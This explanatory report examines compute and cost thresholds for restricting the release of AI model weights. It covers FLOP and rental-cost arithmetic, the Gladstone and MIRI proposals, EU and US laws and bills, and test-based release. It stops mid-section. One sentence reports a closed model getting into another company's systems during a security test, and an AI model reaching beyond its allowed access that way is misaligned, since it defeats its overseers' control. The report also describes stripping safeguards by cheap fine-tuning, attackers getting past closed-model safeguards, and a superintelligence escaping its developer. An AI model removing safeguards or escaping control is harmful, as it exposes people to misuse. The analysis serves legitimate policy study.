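# Using training compute or cost thresholds to regulate the release of AI model weights

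## Training compute, training cost and published weights

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, imposed reporting duties at 10^26 operations. Neither rule stopped developers from publishing a model, whereas a release limit would forbid or restrict publication of a model's weights once the computation used or the money spent on training passed a set amount.

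### What a developer publishes

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that the American company Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion of them. (Researchers also call them parameters.)

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, though it may well sell access to the model over the internet. People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, point out that Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licences and without their training code.

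Publishing a model's weights lets people run it on their own machines and keep sensitive data there, adapt it to a minority language or to medical notes, and study its inner workings, none of which a closed model's customers can do. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026), a study of how to spread Llama 3.1 over several chips, is a small example of research that depends on having the weights. People with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, either by training it a little further on harmful examples or by deleting the code that blocks harmful uses. Meta added Llama 3.1's safety measures mostly in the later stage of training and published the model from both before and after that stage, so downloaders could avoid some of this work by starting from the earlier version.

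Publishing a model's weights also can't be undone. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep using and sharing it. The developer can't fix a flaw in those copies, whereas a company that runs a closed model can fix it for every customer at once or switch the model off. A rule about publication therefore has to work before release, using what people know about the model by then, and training compute is one of the few things they can know early.

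### Counting the computation

During training, a developer shows the model a very large amount of text, cut into tokens (pieces about the length of a short word), and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication.

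Training compute, measured in FLOP, is easily confused with a chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Using ten such chips would cut the time to a tenth without changing the training compute.

For language models there is a rule of thumb, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calls the standard approximation:

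C = 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct the weights takes about 4 more.

Meta's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), report that they trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

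6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is the figure they report themselves. The rule works for older models too. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for a predicted 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP; *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists it at 3.14 × 10^23.

Because the formula multiplies size by data, models of very different sizes can have the same training compute. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 325 billion tokens and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.34 trillion tokens, and their training compute differs by only about 3%. Alibaba's more recent Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's number, but it took more than five times GPT-3's compute because Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Whether a model crosses a compute threshold therefore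 indicates little about how large it is or how hard it is to run.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, N in the formula is the number of parameters used per token, but the computer still has to hold all the parameters in memory.

### From operations to dollars

The cost of compute is proportional to the amount used, so a compute threshold is roughly a cost threshold as well. Converting between them requires knowing how much useful work a chip does in an hour and what that hour costs.

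Meta's run is a good guide to the first. It used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing between 380 and 430 trillion useful FLOP per second. This is about two fifths of the chip's rated speed, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for one another. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, one chip does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million.

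Two dollars an hour was a fair price for renting an H100 for most of 2025 and into early 2026, but it's now low. The rent on a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a chip-market research firm. In April the typical range was $2.10 to $2.70, according to the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The latest figure is $2.95 on 28 November 2026, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

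| Training compute | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $20 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 26 million | $53 million | $78 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | $205 million |

These prices are approximate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Large buyers on long contracts negotiate privately. Prices may also be about to fall, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips in late November. But the table is accurate enough for judging who could afford a training run, because rental prices have changed by less than a factor of two over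 the past year, while the European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

More importantly, the sum covers only one successful run by a team that already knows what it is doing. Before the main run, Meta trained many smaller models, using up to 10^22 FLOP each, to find the best balance of size and data. It also had to collect and clean the text, build storage on 7,500 servers, and deal with breakdowns. Faulty chips alone interrupted the run 148 times in the period for which Meta published a count. The sum also leaves out salaries and failed runs. Bengio and colleagues note that most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to research and development. Someone who downloads the weights avoids all these costs, whereas a competitor building an equal model from scratch would have to pay for much of this work again, less whatever it could learn from the first team's papers.

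### Training a model and running one

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Llama 3.1 405B stores each weight in two bytes, so its weights take up 810 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so eleven chips can hold the model. Chips come in servers of eight, so in practice it runs on two servers, which leaves some memory for the text the model is processing. At $2.95 an hour each, sixteen chips cost about $47 an hour, or around $410,000 a year. Meta trained the model on about a thousand times as many chips. At the speeds above, the arithmetic alone would take those chips 67 days, or a single chip about 3,000 years.

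Smaller models need less hardware. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fits on two chips, and Qwen3-8B uses a fifth of one chip's memory. Rounding the weights to one byte each halves the memory these models need, usually with little loss of quality, and lets the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fit on a single server.

Inference, or running a trained model, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, less than training because the model's weights are not being adjusted. The compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B would therefore be enough for it to process 47 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. A small group with the weights can get a lot of work out of the model for very little money, though it could not rival OpenAI with two servers. A company with millions of users may well spend more on running a model than it did on training it. Newer "reasoning"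 models cost more per answer because they write out long intermediate steps first.

Altering a model is also cheap. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually took about 1% of the compute of the main training run. The largest share they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model, was about 14%. Developers have since put more compute into this stage to teach their models to reason. For Llama 3.1 405B, 1% would cost nearly $800,000 at current chip rents, which is the sort of sum a developer spends on a general improvement. Someone with a narrower aim needs far less. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. If each example were 10,000 tokens long, a single pass through them with Llama 3.1 405B would take 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $50 of chip time. The full cost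 would be higher, because fine-tuning all the weights takes several times as much memory as running the model and getting it right takes more than one attempt, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the $78 million for the main run.

### The largest training runs

Llama 3.1 405B's training run is now far from the largest. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the largest runs used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost about $500 million for computation alone. These two figures are consistent, since $500 million buys 2.4 to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at prices between $2 and $2.95 per GPU-hour. Bengio and colleagues expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

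They also found that the compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year, a little faster than the fourfold a year that Heim and Koessler gave for the period since 2010. At fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest runs grows from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 17 months. If the trend has held since February, the record for training compute in December 2026 is nearly four times what it was then.

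It is unclear how long this growth can last. Bengio and colleagues estimate that supplies of energy, chips and data would allow training compute to grow 125-fold by 2030, while growth at the present rate would be roughly 3,000-fold. At a constant price per operation, scaling up a $500 million run would bring its cost to about $60 billion in the first case and $1.5 trillion in the second. Cheaper computation would lower both costs, but the $60 billion figure is much more plausible.

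### What withholding the weights buys

If a law had forbidden Meta to publish Llama 3.1 405B, anyone who wanted those abilities on their own machines would have had to build an equally capable model without access to the original's weights or outputs (independent reproduction), or wait for someone else to build and publish one. At today's rental prices for computing hardware, the computation would cost $78 million, excluding research and salaries, and better training methods keep reducing the computation required. An individual or a small criminal group could not come close to affording this, but a large company or a government easily could, and if even one of them published its model, others could run it without building their own.

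So the value of a release limit depends heavily on how soon others can build the same model. Withholding the weights achieves little when the delay is short, and researchers and small companies go without the model in the meantime. A longer delay may give governments and companies years to prepare for what the model makes possible.

Supporters of a ban would forbid publishing the weights of models trained with more than a set amount of compute or money, because a release can't be undone and the most expensive models are the hardest for others to reproduce. A more moderate position is to use the threshold only to select models for testing, much like the "initial filter" that Heim and Koessler defend, and to base the decision about release on the results. Opponents of both approaches would set no compute or cost limit on publication, because they think such a number is a poor measure of danger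 and a restriction would do more harm than it prevents.

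## The case for banning publication above a compute limit

The case for a ban starts from the fact that nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake about an open-weight model is permanent. A developer can usually correct a mistake about a closed model.

Safeguards offer little help, because anyone who has the weights can remove them. Safeguards on closed models can fail too. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But attacks on a closed model have to go through the company's servers, where the company can notice them, close the account and fix the weakness, whereas someone with the weights can work in private for as long as they like. Researchers are trying to make open models safer. AE Studio (2026), a company that works with Anthropic on a method called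 modular training, says in a press release that the method could make models both open and safe. The press release is weak evidence, but if the method worked reliably, this step of the argument would fail.

Supporters of a ban doubt that testing each model before publication would catch everything, partly because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a new way of prompting an old model could make it much better at a critical task. The developer could then test the model again, but could withdraw it only if it were closed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) writes in *On the Gladstone Report* that a model's good record while closed is weak evidence that it would stay safe once open. He thinks the evidence is better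 if a clearly stronger model is already open.

The last step is choosing compute as the dividing line. A developer decides roughly how much compute to use before training starts, so it knows in advance which side of the limit the model will fall on. Scher and colleagues say they would rather set limits by what a model can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training. This is a better reason for limiting training than for limiting publication, because a developer that is ready to publish can already test the model. The case for a publication ban therefore depends much more on the claim that tests miss things.

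A little algebra shows how the steps fit together. Suppose publishing a harmless model brings a benefit B, publishing a dangerous one does harm H, and p is the chance that a given model is dangerous. On average, withholding the model is the better choice when

p > B / (B + H).

If the harm from releasing a model would be a thousand times the benefit, a chance of harm just over one in a thousand is enough to justify withholding it. Supporters of a ban think that the harm could be enormous and that no existing test can show its probability to be low enough to justify release. This reasoning assumes that withholding the model prevents the harm, which is true only if nobody else soon publishes an equally capable one.

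### Gladstone AI's action plan

The best-known call for a ban came from Gladstone AI, which TIME described as a four-person company that runs technical briefings on AI for US government employees. The State Department commissioned the company's report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), under a $250,000 contract. *Defense in Depth* draws on conversations with more than 200 people over thirteen months. Its title page states that the views are the authors' own and not the department's.

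According to TIME, the plan said authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violations. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported this as a recommendation to ban open-source releases, which is slightly stronger than asking the government to consider a ban. The recommendation doesn't define "powerful" with a number, and the plan's numerical thresholds are part of a separate proposal for a new federal agency to license developers.

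Mowshowitz says the licensing system has four tiers. Tier 2 starts at 10^23 FLOP, Tier 3 at 10^24 and Tier 4 at 10^25. A model could also qualify for Tier 3 by scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers use to compare language models. Harris and colleagues considered Tier 4 models too risky to develop for now, and they called a leak of Tier 3 weights "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". Mowshowitz infers that developers could not publish Tier 3 weights. This seems right, since requiring a company to protect its weights from theft would achieve little if the company could publish them.

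One of the report's authors replied to Mowshowitz that all of these numbers were examples and not recommendations, so it would be inaccurate to quote 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP as Gladstone's proposed limit. The author also pointed to TIME's account, in which one example limit was just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini, then the leading models from OpenAI and Google. That account is hard to reconcile with the tiers as Mowshowitz gives them, because he cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which is well inside Tier 4.

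Harris and colleagues recommended a way of choosing the limits. They start with the "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch to match the best existing one. Regulators decide how much warning they need and set the limits to match. The plan's example is 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. About 1,100 H100 chips, running at the speed Meta got from its own, could do GPT-4's estimated training computation in that time. A regulator with this goal would therefore have to stop unlicensed groups from assembling more than 1,100, and the limit would have to fall as training methods improve. Publishing GPT-4's weights would have reduced the 18 months to the time needed to download them.

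### MIRI's proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that fears that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) could drive humanity extinct. They propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

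To enforce this, governments would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that they could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the main limit of 10^24, so breaking that limit with an unmonitored cluster would be impractical. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, because efficiency gains would let developers build stronger models without using more compute.

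The limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by present standards. That much compute costs about $2 million at current chip rental prices, and Meta used 38 times as much to train Llama 3.1 405B. Scher and colleagues chose a figure below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with 2025 methods, leaving some room for those methods to improve. They say their numbers are guesses. A precedent for a numerical limit is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They think a numerical limit prevents many arguments about what a treaty means.

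By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with published weights. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using these models. They would instead forbid anyone from using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. This would prevent a major upgrade, but it wouldn't stop someone from removing a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 1,000 long examples would use roughly one four-thousandth of that limit, far too little to trigger monitoring.

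### Why Barnett would act before training

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, argues that governments should prevent catastrophically dangerous models from being made, because they may be unable to contain them afterwards. Its broad definition of such models covers those that could cause a catastrophe directly, those that could substantially help to develop a model that would, and those that people could modify to do either. The last group can include models that are harmless as published.

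Barnett's first reason is that training a leading model, which may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, is much easier to police than running one. Governments can find the few data centres large enough for training, but to control use they would also have to watch small clusters. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of 16 has 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of the largest open models, which Barnett says take up about a terabyte.

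Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem either. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips, and developers save many intermediate versions, so a government could destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. This matters most between countries that don't trust each other. A government that orders a domestic company to keep a model private doesn't need to prove its deletion to anyone, and has more reason to worry about theft.

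Of fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse, and both developing and releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible". After a public release, thousands of people may have the weights and be able to run the model on unmonitored hardware. If the developer had shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might be able to stop them spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to check that they had succeeded.

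Barnett also expects no clear warning before governments reach a point of no return, and so recommends acting early. This is persuasive for weights because they are so easy to copy. The ratings are Barnett's own, and they don't measure how likely any particular model is to be catastrophically dangerous.

### Banning training or banning publication

A ban on training models above a compute limit would also prevent their publication, but a ban on publication alone is much narrower. OpenAI could still train a model above the limit, use it and sell access to it. Customers would keep most of the benefits, and the government would need a law that binds developers but wouldn't need inspectors in data centres. However, someone might still steal the weights, and the developer might lose control of the model.

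People tend to choose between a publication ban and a training limit according to what they fear. A publication ban deals with strangers who download a model and misuse it. It does nothing about a superintelligence that escapes from the company that built it, which is why MIRI wants to limit training. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is also a moratorium on development. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives 10^27 FLOP as an example of a training limit, along with a limit on how fast anyone may run a model.

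Others want to restrict both training and the publication of weights. Gladstone's plan combines a licensing system for training with a possible ban on publishing weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into action senate AI roadmap* asked the US Senate to ensure that a bill on exporting AI systems had no loophole for published weights, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) later argued for a moratorium on advanced systems.

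*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could verify international AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Only four specify limits, all on training. The table lists these limits alongside Gladstone's examples and the numbers Mowshowitz preferred.

| Proposal | Separate limit on publication (FLOP) | Limit on training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's examples, as Mowshowitz reads them | 10^24 | 10^25 |
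| Mowshowitz | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^27 to 10^28 |
| Scher and colleagues | none | 10^24 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10^25 |
| Miotti | none | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | none | 10^27 |

The training limits in the four proposals range from about $2 million of computation to about $2 billion. Mowshowitz gave the clearest number for a publication ban while criticising Gladstone's examples as too strict. Most of the people who most want to stop publication have not named a compute limit, and most of those who have named one want to stop training above it.

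### Harmless models above the limit

A limit low enough to be safe will also catch many harmless models. In MIRI's proposal, for example, Scher and colleagues would let people keep using the dozens of existing models above 10^24 FLOP, including Llama 3.1 405B, and Barnett explains that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. Yet the agreement would ban training a new model with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, even if the new model were no more capable.

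Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Gladstone's tiers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell in Tier 3, and he thought publishing its weights would not be a big deal. He also saw no practical way to keep models as good as GPT-4 from becoming generally available for long. In July of the same year, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with nearly twice GPT-4's estimated compute.

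Supporters reply that a limit that is too loose is harder to correct than one that is too strict. Governments can raise a strict limit, and developers can then publish the models they withheld, but nobody can undo a publication that a loose limit allowed. Supporters also want a margin for better training methods, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in a few years will probably be much more capable than one trained with the same compute today. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that regulators will probably never lower a limit, so a suitable one might have to exclude GPT-4 from the start.

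Scher and colleagues try to reduce the burden of a strict limit by allowing exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. These exceptions would help developers of specialised systems but do little for someone who wants to publish a general-purpose language model. Governments may also be slow to raise a limit. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that systems above a compute threshold may turn out to pose few or manageable risks, and says updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. Under MIRI's agreement, either the United States or China could veto a change.

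The reply is much stronger for the largest new models than for models at 10^24 FLOP. Developers have published many models around that level, and even MIRI doesn't consider the existing ones catastrophically dangerous, so p in the formula above is small for another model like them. Developers have no such experience with a model trained on far more compute than any published before it. This favours a limit near the top of the current range over one at 10^24, although a higher limit leaves a smaller safety margin if training methods improve.

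Some people share these worries about published weights but still reject a fixed limit. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness. A developer could share a more capable model after demonstrating that it was safe in its context, and would withhold it or restrict access if there were a credible threat. Whether this is better than a ban depends on how much safety tests can show about a model before the developer shares its weights.

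## The case for using compute to select models for testing

A government could use a compute threshold to decide which models need testing, rather than to ban publication above it. A developer planning a training run above the threshold would tell a regulator, test the finished model for dangerous abilities, and publish the weights only if the results were acceptable. Developers could publish models below the threshold without permission.

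Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of this use of compute. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likewise call for treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent. Some companies have taken a similar view. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal in which Microsoft suggested that a compute threshold might be the best option then available for defining which models a law should cover.

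### Why compute, and why only as a filter

Compute is useful to a regulator because it correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text, and models that predict text better tend to be better at other things. Heim and Koessler expect more capable models to be riskier, partly because many abilities, such as hacking, have harmful uses, and partly because people rely more on a capable model, so more goes wrong when it fails.

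Other measures track risk more closely, but they become available too late. A model can't be tested for hacking skill until it exists, and it has no users until its developer releases it. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards, because a company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data.

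A developer that cuts its compute to evade a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which is what the regulator wanted. Better training methods let developers get more from the same compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as a gradual drift that regulators can correct for. Because compute is expensive, a threshold also exempts university groups and others with little money from testing.

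Compute is still not a good measure of danger, because some models trained with a great deal of it pose little risk and some trained with much less could do serious harm. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, and research that Heim and Koessler cite suggests the gains can equal those from 5 to 20 times more training compute. They conclude that tests of what a model can do, rather than compute alone, should generally determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

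They make an exception for precautionary measures, which a regulator may impose on the basis of compute alone as long as it can lift them later if they turn out to be unnecessary. A permanent ban on releasing weights above a compute threshold wouldn't meet this condition, but holding the weights back while testers examine the model would, because the developer can still publish them a month late.

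Early notice matters less for a rule about publication than for one about training, but it still gives evaluators time to prepare. It also prompts developers who intend to publish to consider leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because removing that knowledge after training is much harder. The threshold's main purpose, though, is to keep the number of models to be tested manageable.

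### How accurate the tests would have to be

Supporters of a ban doubt that tests catch enough. The algebra from the case for a ban can be extended to show how much they need to catch. As before, B is the benefit of publishing a harmless model, H is the harm from publishing a dangerous one, and p is the chance that a given model is dangerous. Let m be the share of dangerous models that a test misses, and suppose for simplicity that it never fails a harmless one. Publishing every model that passes does more good than harm on average when

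(1 − p)B > pmH, or m < (1 − p)B / (pH).

If the harm from a dangerous model is a thousand times the benefit of a harmless one, and one model in a hundred is dangerous, a test can miss just under a tenth of the dangerous models and still be good enough to justify releasing the models that pass. If one model in ten is dangerous, the test can miss no more than about one in 110 of them. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why people who agree about the quality of today's tests can still disagree about releasing a model. Someone who thinks dangerous models are rare can accept a mediocre test, while someone who expects most frontier models to be dangerous needs a nearly perfect one, which nobody has shown to exist.

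The same reasoning can be used to set the compute threshold. Models below the threshold are released untested, which is equivalent to using a test that misses every dangerous model. With the same ratio of harm to benefit, this is acceptable only while fewer than about one model in a thousand is dangerous, so the threshold should be roughly the amount of compute at which a model's chance of being dangerous reaches one in a thousand. Nobody can determine this amount directly, which is one reason existing thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

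### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act is the strictest law now in force that uses a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". This presumption is a filter in Heim and Koessler's sense, because the developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

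Open-weight developers can lose two exemptions when a model crosses the threshold. Article 53 of the Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. Article 54 exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Both exemptions end once a model counts as posing systemic risk. Some open-weight developers never had them, because the exemptions require a licence that lets people freely use, modify and share the model. All developers, open or closed, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

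A developer above the threshold must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. It may then publish the weights. Some of these duties suit open models poorly. Guarding weights that anyone can download achieves little, and a developer can't see what people do with their own copies, so it will learn about incidents only if someone tells it. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall of published weights would reach only the copies on sites that cooperate.

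### California's vetoed bill and the state laws that followed

California's Senate Bill 1047 is an example of a law that comes close to a ban without mentioning one. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million. The cost condition would have excluded very few models above the compute threshold, because at the speed Meta got from its H100 chips, 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million only if the chips rent for under $1.44 an hour.

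Before training such a model, a developer had to have protections against "unsafe post-training modifications" and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A company can switch off a closed model, but not copies on other people's computers. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024), by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the shutdown duty applied only to models and derivatives that the developer "controlled", and that it was unclear whether this included published ones. The duty would have been impossible to meet if it included them and easy to meet otherwise.

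The duty to prevent unsafe modifications was probably the bigger obstacle. Developers publish weights so that other people can modify them, and Fenwick thought it would be hard to define a reasonable protection for such a model, let alone build one. The bill would have shifted responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. But removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute and money, so the person most likely to make the model dangerous would have stayed well below both thresholds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

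California's later law, SB 53, keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and drops both duties. Under the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the total includes later fine-tuning by the developer, and a "large" developer is one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that meets these requirements can publish its weights.

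New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act are very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The main difference is that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The audits and risk frameworks become compulsory only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them.

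*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a check on the developer's compliance. A company could therefore pass the audit by following its own framework and still publish a dangerous model. The state laws use compute to choose which developers must explain themselves, but they let the developer decide whether to release a model. They are closer to a reporting system than to the two-stage test that Heim and Koessler describe.

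### The federal bills

The main bill in Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July with four colleagues. It also starts at 10^26 FLOP, but it places more duties on larger developers. Every developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a risk framework and an annual audit. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge, at least twice a year, whether their precautions are adequate.

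Under the bill, if a company has been selling access to a closed model and then publishes the weights, this can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new risk assessment and a new report. This is sensible because a model that is safe enough on the company's servers may be too dangerous when anyone can run it. But the bill lets the company publish the report and the weights at the same time, so outsiders may not see the assessment until it is too late to act on it.

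The Secretary of Commerce would need an emergency order to stop a release. The order could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. It would also cover fine-tuned versions and merges with other models, which suggests that the drafters had open weights in mind. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them, but it wouldn't clearly bind a stranger who had already downloaded the model and was working alone. An order could therefore stop a planned release but would have little effect once the weights were public.

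Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold as training methods improve, and to raise it if the models it covers prove fairly harmless. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise its threshold but not lower it, although the bill requires them to take better training methods into account.

A 2025 Senate bill comes closer to making release depend on testing. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would run an evaluation programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody could deploy such a system without complying with the programme's rules. The bill explicitly counts open-source release as deployment and sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request.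 Developers would have to take part in the programme before releasing a system, which is easier than having to pass its tests.

Neither bill is law. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one of the House bill's sponsors wanted a committee to take it up in September. By mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. If passed, the FRONTIER Act would override much of the three state laws, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names as its targets.

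| Law or bill | Threshold (FLOP) | Size of developer | Status | Main duties for a developer publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | any | in force | notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents; no open-source exemptions |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, costing over $100 million | any | vetoed 2024 | be able to shut the model down; prevent unsafe modifications |
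| California SB 53 | 10^26 | more duties above $500 million revenue | in force | publish a report on the model; report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | close to SB 53 | close to SB 53 | enacted | close to SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | close to SB 53 | more duties above $500 million revenue | starts January 2027 | close to SB 53, plus a yearly audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | three tiers | before the House | publish a risk report by the time of release; obey emergency orders |
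| S. 2938 | 10^26 | any | before the Senate | take part in federal evaluation |

None of the laws in force forbids publication above its threshold. (A US export rule of 2025, which the government soon withdrew, restricted only weights that developers had not published.)

The federal government already reviews some models before release, under a voluntary programme about which it has disclosed little. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a trade group for smaller companies. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. Under the exclusion, the government would have no chance to review that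 version, which, unlike the closed model, Meta could not withdraw after release.

### Anthropic's framework and Amodei's statement

Some of the companies that would have to undergo testing want stricter rules than the states have passed. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (June 2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It suggested adding a capability threshold later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

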